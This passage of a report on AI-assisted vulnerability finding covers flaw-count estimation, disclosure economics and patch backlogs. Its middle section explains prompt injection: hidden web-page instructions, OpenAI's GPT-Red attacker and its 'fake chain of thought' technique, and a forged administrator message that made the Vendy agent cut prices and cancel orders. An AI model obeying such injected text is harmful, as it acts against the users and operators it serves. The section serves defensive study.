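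The same counts also give a rough estimate of the number of unseen flaws. Böhme uses a formula from the statistician Anne Chao, which squares the number of flaws seen once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice. If 30 flaws appear in only one report and 20 appear in exactly two, the estimate is 30² / (2 × 20), or about 22 unseen flaws.

If no search has found a flaw, then no flaw has appeared exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That is too optimistic even after a hundred runs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) avoids this problem for fuzzing by counting more than flaws. He treats each observable program behavior, such as following a certain path through the code, as a species, and each generated input as an animal caught by an ecologist. Because an input that causes an error would count as a new species, the chance that the next input causes the first error can't be higher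 than the chance that it produces a new behavior.

For example, a fuzzer might generate a million inputs without a crash, with 20 paths coming up exactly once. The chance that the next input does something new is then about 20 in a million, and the chance of a crash is no higher. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for another million inputs could still see up to about 20 new behaviours, any of which might be a flaw.

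Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical open-source programs, which he fuzzed for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved with more inputs. This was better than he had reason to expect, because his fuzzer, AFL, keeps inputs that reached new code and builds further inputs from them. The chance of hitting a given error therefore rises during the campaign, so an estimate from earlier inputs can be too low for later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) analysed this problem, which they call adaptive bias, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and proposed new estimators that account for it.

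Researchers are still working out how far to trust such numbers. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) notes that the usual method estimates how many new pieces of code the next input will reach. That figure is an upper bound on the chance of reaching anything new. It can be well above the true chance, because a single input that enters a new function may reach dozens of new lines at once. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking the estimators on artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

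An AI search is harder to fit into this scheme than a fuzzer. It may consist of a few hundred runs that each take a lot of compute, rather than millions of inputs that each take little, and a harness that feeds findings back into new tasks adapts at least as much as AFL does. A company can still count how many confirmed flaws were found by only one run. If most of them were, the search is clearly unfinished. If nearly every flaw was found by several runs, this model, in this harness, has little left to find.

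### Why a better model cancels the estimates

All three methods estimate what a particular searcher would find next, not how many flaws the product has. In his account of certification, Böhme says that a tester can calculate only the risk from an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency.

A flaw that the company's model would not find in a million runs may turn up in half of a stronger model's runs. Empty runs by the company's model, however many, are then no evidence about the stronger model's chances of finding it. Two searches with the company's model can find exactly the same flaws and both miss this one. Good-Turing also fails, because a flaw that the company's model can't find adds nothing to the count of flaws found once. Empty runs are just as uninformative about an attacker who has the same model but better tools, or access to a running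 system that the testers examined only as source code.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, created almost exactly this situation. They first ran a fuzzer for 72 hours on each of 11 widely used programs, by which time it had reached most of the code that was easy to reach. Then they gave the results to five AI models as a starting point and let each model search every program for 12 hours. The models found 13 confirmed bugs in six of the programs. An estimate from the fuzzer's last few hours would probably have been low, and correct for the fuzzer. It would have been no guide to what the models were about to find. (Not all of the 13 need be vulnerabilities, as the models looked for any kind of misbehaviour.)

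Changing the model can have a similar effect. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI agents on code changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities. With the same harness and reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. The largest gains were in finding logic errors and numbers that overflow the space reserved for them.

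Those two figures are about the best available measure of how much a head start helps. If a company searches with GPT-6 Sol and fixes everything it finds, four of these flaws remain for an attacker with GPT-5.6 Sol to find. If the company has the older model and the attacker has the newer one, 58 remain. An empty result from an older model is therefore weak protection, and the company has to search again when a stronger model appears.

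### Whether finding flaws reduces risk

The estimates don't show whether finding flaws makes a company's customers safer at all. The security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that the evidence that it does was poor.

His argument begins with a researcher who discovers a flaw in widely used software and can either report it or keep quiet. If the researcher reports it, the developer publishes a patch. Attackers learn about the flaw from the patch and break into machines whose owners have not installed it yet. Call the damage from these attacks the public cost. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case the attacker first exploits it in secret, which adds a private cost. Later the flaw becomes known anyway, and the public cost follows. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

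chance of rediscovery × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

Rescorla then tried to estimate that chance. If people were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should be finding fewer as the program aged. If the rate didn't fall, the supply was practically endless, and an attacker would hardly ever find the same flaw as a researcher. He looked at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 and found no clear decline in any of them. He also analysed 1,391 vulnerabilities by age. Even without correcting for biases in the data that exaggerated the decline, he found that it took about two and a half years for half of the flaws to be found.

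Rescorla's data came from a public catalogue that often recorded the wrong starting date for a flaw. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter therefore went through the source code of OpenBSD by hand to find when each flaw had entered it. They tracked the flaws already present in a version from May 1998. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second half, a statistically significant drop. Using a model fitted to the data, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of these old flaws by the end. Since 87 had been found, about 42 would remain.

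The decline was slow even in OpenBSD, a project known for its security audits, where finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. It concluded that both had become more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

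Falling reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they could not adjust for the searchers' effort or skill. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people who committed security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That is consistent with people finding flaws in proportion to the effort they put in, but it would also happen if a project assigned more programmers whenever more flaws came in.

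Events in 2026 cast doubt on the idea that the decline in OpenBSD measured all the remaining flaws. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found there was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Firefox had also been getting safer by later researchers' measure, and then Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research on vulnerabilities, found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were several times more common than before. The earlier searchers may well have been running out of flaws they could find, but Lbath and colleagues still treat depletion as an open question.

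Most of Rescorla's objection doesn't apply to a product that has not launched. The public harm he describes falls on customers who haven't installed the patch, and before launch there are no customers. A company that fixes a flaw at that stage reveals nothing and leaves nobody exposed, so even a small chance of rediscovery makes the repair worthwhile, provided that the search isn't too expensive. The exception is a flaw in a shared component, since repairing it in public may expose every other product that uses the component. In a footnote, Rescorla allowed that finding flaws might be worthwhile if a developer could fix them without disclosing them, and he exempted research on automatic discovery from his conclusion.

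### How often two searchers find the same flaw

For software already in use, the argument depends on whether other people would find the same bugs. Thor Lancelot Simon challenged Rescorla on this almost immediately, writing on a mailing list in June 2004 that, in his experience, others were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

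Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, supplied some of the missing evidence by searching Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws that two or more people had reported independently. He found 14 among the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited anyone, or 7.7%. This is probably an undercount, because a second report could appear only if it arrived before Microsoft finished the patch, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

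Lbath and colleagues cite another estimate, that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held zero-days each year. If that rate stayed constant, they would rediscover about a quarter within five years.

These figures refute the idea that rediscovery almost never happens, but under Rescorla's inequality, reporting a flaw could still do more harm than good. At a rediscovery rate of 7.7%, reporting is worthwhile only if secret attacks would do more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. Someone who accepted Rescorla's other assumptions in 2005 could have accepted Ozment's numbers and still thought researchers should not report the flaws they find.

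The assumption that people find flaws in a more or less random order has weakened the most over time. Rescorla thought it was roughly right because different researchers would examine different parts of a program. Ozment's first reason to doubt it was that people who use similar tools tend to find similar flaws. That reason became stronger in 2026, when a great many people began to use the same few models.

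The effect soon became visible in Linux. In April, Willison quoted Willy Tarreau, who works on the list that receives Linux kernel security reports. Reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and most were now correct. Every day, two people using the same or slightly different tools would report the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "enormous duplication". According to new project documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day.

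The project therefore now requires people to report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about a flaw, and if three researchers found it on the same day, an attacker could have found it too.

These accounts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-found bugs were reported only once. Controlled tests come closer to giving one. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, only 38 of the 265 confirmed security flaws (14%) were each found by just one model. When the study also included ordinary bugs, the share rose to 28%.

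This rediscovery rate is much higher than Ozment's 7.7%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The models all searched the same code with the same scanner, while the researchers in Ozment's study could look anywhere in Microsoft's products. An attacker who picks a different program, or a different part of one, will overlap less with the defenders.

Open-ended searches seem to overlap less. In SWE-Test, the five models made 18 detections of 13 different bugs. Six of the bugs were in programs where only one model found anything, so only one model found each of them. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that another detection would have been a new bug was therefore at least 6 in 18. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that five models with 12 hours each were far from finding all the bugs.

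Different models also miss many of the same flaws. In the test of code changes, each of the four best agents found about three quarters of the vulnerabilities. If agents missed flaws independently, three such agents would together miss only one in 64, but the three leading agents together missed about one in ten. All eight agents together found only one more vulnerability than the best four and missed 23. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* similarly found that models reliably caught familiar problems, such as passwords written into the code, but did worse on missing resource limits and insecure connections.

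Shared blind spots make the capture-recapture estimate too low, as in the example with 119 hard flaws that both searches missed. They matter less to a company mainly worried about an attacker with a similar model, since that attacker misses the hard flaws too. Strong overlap between the company's findings and the attacker's makes the company's work more useful, because it repairs flaws the attacker would have found. Reporting is the better choice under Rescorla's own inequality if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%, even when secret attacks would do only a quarter as much damage as public ones.

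The harm he attributes to public disclosure may be growing too, because a model that can find a flaw can also study a patch and work out what it fixed. Lbath and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack. On balance, the case for finding and fixing flaws is stronger when attackers and defenders have similar models, but only while the models stay similar. The flaws that are hard to find also remain in the product, where whoever gets the next model first could find them.

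### What benchmark scores leave out

A company can measure what share of known vulnerabilities its model finds by testing it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that contains them. However, a model that finds 90% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark may not find 90% of the flaws in the company's product.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because known flaws are the ones somebody has already found. Suppose the 60 flaws that the first search found in the product with 200 flaws become a benchmark. The second search finds 30 of these, so it scores 50%, but it finds only 20 of the other 140, or 14%. The benchmark score is higher because 36 of the 60 flaws are easy to find, compared with four of the other 140. A company that wants to know what is left in its product needs the lower figure, which it can't get from a list of known flaws.

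Shi, Lin and colleagues make the same objection to earlier benchmarks and add two more. First, some tests give credit only for one particular flaw, so a model that finds a different real flaw scores nothing, which makes the result too low. Second, a model may have read the answers in its training data. They cite an analysis that found a leakage rate of about 14% for a leading model on one older set of hacking puzzles.

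Memory doesn't seem to explain everything. In the test of code changes, four of the five models that the researchers could check did several points worse on vulnerabilities dated after their training data ended, and one did slightly better. All of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

A company could plant its own flaws, which would be unpublished and which it could count exactly. But Shi, Lin and colleagues say artificial flaws rarely resemble real ones. They instead used a fuzzer to reach places deep inside real programs, then asked models to work out an input that would reach the same places. The best model succeeded in 55% of the tasks when it could see how close it was getting. The test measures an ability needed to find flaws, and there are no published answers to memorise. However, it can't show how models do in places that fuzzers never reach, because the fuzzer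 had already reached every place tested.

Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by how much of the work they can do without human help. They measure correctness by the share of reported flaws that reviewers confirm, because reviewers cannot check the flaws a system missed. A model could therefore score 100% by reporting one real flaw and missing a thousand others.

Before trusting an empty result, a company can check for a broken search by putting a few old vulnerabilities back into a copy of its product and running the same harness on it. If the model misses flaws that people found years ago, something is wrong with the prompt, the tools or the permissions, and the empty result is very weak evidence that the product is secure.

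## Testing AI products with an AI attacker

Many companies also sell products built on a language model, such as a chatbot that answers customers or an agent that reads a user's email and books meetings. A company can search the code in these products for flaws, as it would with any other software. But an attacker can also mislead the model with words, without exploiting any flaw in the code.

In the earlier example, a title that is too long overwrites memory in the image library every time. A sentence that misleads a model may work on one try and fail on the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore have to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds. The repairs are also different, because the developer can train the model further on examples of the attack or add a filter that checks the model's input text and its actions. Further training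 can change the model's behavior on unrelated tasks, so the developer then has to check that it still does its normal work.

### Hidden instructions on a web page

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's owner has added a sentence below the recipe, in white text on a white background, saying that every summary must end by recommending a certain brand of saucepan. The user can't see this sentence, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the page and has to work out that it isn't part of the user's request. The attack succeeds if the assistant ends its summary by recommending the saucepan.

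A stray advertisement does little harm, but an assistant that can also read the user's email might follow a hidden instruction to forward some of it. The user may never notice, since most people look only at the final answer.

This example is an indirect injection, because the text comes from a third party. In a direct injection, the user types the attack, for instance to make a shop's chatbot break the shop's rules. Developers try to prevent both by training models to put the developer's rules ahead of the user's requests, and the user's requests ahead of anything in a web page, file or email. In December 2025 OpenAI admitted that there may never be a full solution, according to The Decoder.

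### How GPT-Red builds an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI says it keeps the model internal so that attackers can't use the malicious skills it learned (*GPT‑Red*, 2026).

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the attacker may see and change. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data or delete a folder. It also gets one place to put its text, which might be a web page, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the page or file. It may not edit the user's own instruction files or change how the agent's tools work, because a real outsider couldn't.

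GPT-Red drafts an attack and sends it to the model under attack, called the defender. It gets a record of what the defender did, edits the draft and tries again. It can also write short programs that test many versions at once. In one published run, the defender's rules required it to report the first European car brand in a message. The attacker's message named Audi and then BMW, but labelled the Audi line as a database record that didn't belong to the message. GPT-Red tried five wordings, five times each. Four of them produced the wrong answer, BMW, every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four that always worked.

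Anyone with an account on a public product can retry in this way. GPT-Red often has more information than these users, because it may see every step the defender took and how likely the defender was to choose each word.

GPT-Red succeeds partly because it can retry its attacks. OpenAI repeated a 2025 competition in which people had attacked agents through outside content, this time with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test its drafts. A company without GPT-Red could therefore get some of the benefit by letting an ordinary strong model test and revise its attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

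GPT-Red's special training helped most on hard problems. When both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten test scenarios, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red continued to make progress on the harder ones.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a complete product, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation. It then sent the real agent a message with forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

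### Training attacker and defender together

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. This training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent main models.

Each round starts with a normal task for the defender, such as researching a question on the web. The training software chooses a goal for the attacker and where the attacker's text will go. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by being too long or in the wrong format, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it and the defender continues the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's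 task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. Training then adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

As defenders learn to resist one trick, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

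A smaller experiment supports the choice to train both sides. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and one that kept learning. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

GPT-Red's early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. It later learned to write text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, which OpenAI calls a "fake chain of thought". In one example, a user asked for a printable agenda for a children's football camp. A search result contained text that looked like the assistant's notes to itself, including a reminder that fees must go to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 treated the notes as its own and put the account number in the agenda, but GPT-5.6 identified the injection and ignored it. In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker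 to break its own models*, Choquette-Choo compares the technique to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it.

Researchers outside OpenAI discovered the same trick at about the same time, so keeping GPT-Red internal doesn't keep all of its attacks secret. That is a good reason to train defenders against them early.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training it. OpenAI sorted one set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. It also left some kinds of tasks, including all agentic coding, out of the training to see whether the model's resistance to attacks would carry over to them.

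### What changed in GPT-5.6

The resistance carried over, though not completely. On the saved attacks and unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. OpenAI found no loss in the model's normal abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds results for older, known attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates for new attacks by GPT-Red. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

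| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks in a user's message | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Over 90% (GPT-5) | Under 23% | The Next Web |
| Known attacks through connected services | 35.1% (GPT-5.1), 0% (GPT-5.5) | 0% | OpenAI |
| Known attacks through search and other tools | 57.7% (GPT-5.1), 30.3% (GPT-5.4) | 9.0% | OpenAI |
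| New direct attacks by GPT-Red | Not given | 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| New indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Not given | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The last four figures for GPT-5.6 are for Sol, the largest model in the family. The smaller Terra and Luna did slightly better against new indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%, so a more capable model is not automatically harder to mislead.

The comparisons with GPT-5.1 exaggerate what GPT-Red contributed. OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker to train several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models changed in other ways too. A closer baseline is the company's best model from four months before GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed six times as often on the hardest test of direct attacks. Even that difference includes the effects of OpenAI's other improvements in those months.

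GPT-Red's 84% and 3.77% success rates measure different things, so they don't show a decline. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which it eventually found an attack that worked. The 3.77% is the share of all its attempts that worked, including early drafts. Suppose GPT-Red makes 25 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and 94 of the 2,500 attempts succeed, a rate of about 3.8%. The successes could all come from four weak scenarios, or there could be one in each of 94 scenarios, which would mean that GPT-Red eventually succeeded in nearly every scenario. A company therefore needs both numbers to judge how safe its agent is.

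### Other attackers and outside tests

OpenAI built the attacker (GPT-Red), the defender (GPT-5.6) and most of the tests, and outsiders can't run GPT-Red to check the results. A defender trained against one attacker may mainly have learned to resist that attacker's usual methods. GPT-Red has also been trained less on instructions hidden in images and attacks spread over a long conversation, so GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence that it can resist those kinds of attack.

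OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 by replaying the attacks that people, not GPT-Red, wrote for the 2025 competition, and all of them failed. That is encouraging, but people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to the new one.

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach in training its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better check, done with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. Gray Swan estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against GPT-6 Astra.

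On OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, the success rate of indirect attacks fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Gray Swan's figures fell only about threefold. The tests count successes differently, but if Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, its results would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. By that rough conversion, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded more often than Gray Swan's against Sol, the older model, but less often against Astra. This could be because some of Astra's improvement was specific to the kind of attacker it had trained against, or because the scenarios differed. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on and doesn't specify whether Sol had them too, so the safeguards may also have contributed to the improvement on Gray Swan's test.

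Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that adapt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers coding, computer use and web browsing, along with attacks by outside testers. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. These rates are well below OpenAI's. The two companies may not have used the same attacks, so this isn't a fair ranking, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-Red has put OpenAI ahead.

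There is less to compare at Google. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on defending its Gemini models and group it with earlier projects that either used attackers without special training or trained them for narrow goals in a few settings. An older Gray Swan test found attack success rates as high as 92% against a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but both models are now out of date.

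### Why a low success rate still matters

Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 web pages a day for its staff, and one page in 1,000 contains a hidden attack. The assistant then meets 10 attacks a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. If each has a 3.77% chance of success, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company should expect about 11 successful attacks a month. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, it should expect 0.63. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in the month is

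1 − (1 − 0.0021)^300 ≈ 47%

A model that resists 99.79% of attacks would therefore still have almost an even chance of obeying at least one of them.

In practice, attacks are not independent. In the older Gray Swan test, one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%, according to The Decoder. Independent attempts would have given about 38% and 99%. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others, so repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent. For the company in the example, this could make a month without any success more likely than 53%, but the expected number of successes would stay at 0.63, so the months with any success would average more of them.

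The average rate can also greatly understate the risk from a patient attacker, who can rehearse first, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. If the attacker finds a wording that works half the time and puts it on ten pages that the assistant will read, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%. But most hidden instructions on real websites are probably much cruder than GPT-Red's. The share of pages with attacks used here is invented, and a company would need to estimate it for its own product.

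OpenAI's rates also don't account for the filters and other protections around the model, which can make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as a browsing agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but by a common rule of thumb, the true rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

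Companies can also limit what a misled agent can do. TechRepublic recommends that ordinary code check every action against the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and deletions. Vendy changed its prices because a message appeared to come from an administrator. If the software had checked the sender's account before allowing a price change, the forged message would probably have failed even though the model accepted it.

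## Repairing flaws and getting the fixes to users

A confirmed flaw in ordinary software can hurt people until somebody writes a fix, tests it and gets it onto their machines. AI models have so far sped up the search for flaws much more than these later steps, which were already slow. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) cites earlier research in which half of all vulnerabilities took more than a year to resolve.

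### Patches in open-source projects

The longest public record comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. Patches took two weeks on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched, and so leaves out the slowest repairs.

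Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get to fix a flaw. Some projects patch flaws without a public advisory, so Anthropic may miss the fix. And many maintainers were already overloaded.

Later figures make the first reason less convincing. A post on Openwall (2026) quotes the May totals for all levels of severity, and Anthropic gives the same totals for November:

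| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, every report in the May column was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have been unpatched.

Some of these reports will never lead to a patch, because maintainers may decide that a bug is harmless. Anthropic also lowered its November total after finding that many reports were duplicates. The patch count is uncertain too, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws when Garrity counted 202 in the company's ledger. The percentages are rough, but the number of reports without a patch has clearly grown a great deal.

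### Companies that repair their own code

Claude Security customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in Anthropic's whole programme by November. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private reporting. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the customers found, how serious they were or how many engineers worked on them.

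A post on Shostack + Friends Blog calls the contrast between the companies' enthusiasm and the 97 open-source patches "really shocking". It argues that if people can trust language models to develop software, the models should be writing working patches, and that they aren't.

Chrome's record suggests that they can, given enough support. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that models now draft fixes for most vulnerabilities. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google has engineers to review the drafts and machines to test them on every system Chrome supports. A volunteer who receives the same draft still has to understand it, test it and take responsibility for it.

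Mozilla pays staff to work on Firefox, which is open source, but the repairs still took an unusual effort. After Anthropic reported its first bug, Mozilla asked for more, then pulled in several engineering teams and handled the results much as it would a security emergency, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's campaign, or about one for every four fixes made in April. Axios points out that many open-source projects have small teams and few security staff.

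### How a backlog grows

If a company confirms flaws faster than it can fix them and test the fixes, its backlog grows each week by the difference. Suppose a scanner reports 100 suspected flaws a week in a company's product, and 80% of them are real. The staff can check 50 reports a week, so they confirm 40 flaws, and the engineers can fix and test 30. The backlog then grows by 10 flaws a week and reaches 120 after 12 weeks.

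By then another 600 reports are waiting for someone to check them, and about 480 of those describe real flaws. In total, 600 real flaws that the scanner reported are still in the product. The company could respond in several ways:

| Change | Confirmed per week | Fixed per week | Confirmed but unfixed after 12 weeks | Real flaws left, out of 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 120 | 600 |
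| Twice as much triage | 80 | 30 | 600 | 600 |
| A third more fixing | 40 | 40 | 0 | 480 |
| Both | 80 | 40 | 480 | 480 |
| A narrower scan, with 35 reports a week | 28 | 28 | 0 | 624 |

More triage alone doesn't reduce the number of flaws in the product, because the engineers still fix only 30 a week. But it lets them choose the worst 30 from 80 confirmed flaws instead of 40, and fixing the worst flaws may matter more than reducing the total. Adding engineers reduces the total, but once they can fix 40 a week, extra engineers don't help unless someone also checks more reports.

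The narrower scan produces an empty list but the least secure product, at least by this count, because the flaws it no longer reports are still there. It can be the right choice if the company first scans the code that outsiders can reach and leaves the rest for later. But a manager who judges progress by the length of the list would prefer it just because the list is empty, which is the wrong reason.

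Anthropic's open-source figures fit the same simple model. Between May and November, maintainers received about 149 reports a week from Anthropic and patched about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. To keep up, they would have had to patch flaws more than six times as fast, or somewhat less if many reports needed no patch.

Suspected flaws wait in an earlier queue before they reach this one. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its 23,019 suspected flaws at its pace so far. Triage will rule out many of them, which would shorten the queue, but the estimate also assumes that the models find no more, and by November they had produced 37,966.

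### Fixes that break something else

Cloudflare reports that some security teams now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw being published. Its engineers think many of those teams will regret it. If testing a patch takes a day, a team can meet a two-hour target only by skipping the tests, and the new bugs that get through tend to be worse than the one being fixed.

When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few went out that fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare doesn't say how many patches the model wrote, so we can't calculate a failure rate to compare with that of human programmers, whose patches also sometimes break things.

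For example, the image library described earlier overwrites adjacent memory when a title exceeds 64 characters. A model might fix this by making the library reject any image with a longer title. The test image that used to crash the library now produces an error message, so the fix seems to work. But some customers have old photos with long titles, which used to open without visible trouble because the damage happened to be harmless. After the update, those photos no longer open. A better fix would cut the title to 64 characters and show the picture.

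Regression tests are meant to catch such mistakes. After each change, they run the program on cases with known correct results and report any difference. A good set for the library would include ordinary photos, photos with long titles and photos in the older format. The engineers would also add the attacker's image, so that a test fails if a later change brings the flaw back. The tests can still miss a problem if the set lacks the kind of photo that triggers it, such as one with a long title. A model that didn't account for customers with such photos when it wrote the fix may also leave those photos out of the tests it writes.

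Google divides the repair work among several agents. One proposes possible fixes, and a critic picks the best and sends it back for changes, as a human reviewer would. Other agents write tests and make sure they run on all the systems Chrome supports. A developer reviews the result only after these steps. Google says that automating the test-writing alone can save weeks of a developer's time, but it doesn't report how often developers reject a fix or how many fixes caused new problems.

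Outsiders who send patches have less information to work with. When Claude found its first Firefox bug, Anthropic researchers checked its proposed patch themselves before sending it to Mozilla. Such checks are worthwhile because a patch can be wrong or incomplete. One patch that curl received in November would have introduced the flaw it was supposed to fix, and incomplete fixes led Netskope to its two best component flaws.

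Cloudflare recommends easing the time pressure by reducing the danger while a flaw remains unpatched. A filter in front of the program can stop an attack from reaching the flaw, and internal barriers can keep an intruder in one part of the system. Cloudflare sells products that do this, so the advice suits its business, but it is still sound for a flaw whose fix needs a day of testing. A product that hasn't launched needs these defenses less, because its developers can run the slow tests while no customer is exposed.

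### What a published fix gives away

As Rescorla assumed, a security fix shows attackers where the flaw is in older versions. In an open-source project, the fix often becomes public before users can install it. Programmers call this delay the patch gap. Companies that keep their source code secret have a similar problem, because Netskope's model could work from two installed versions of a program.

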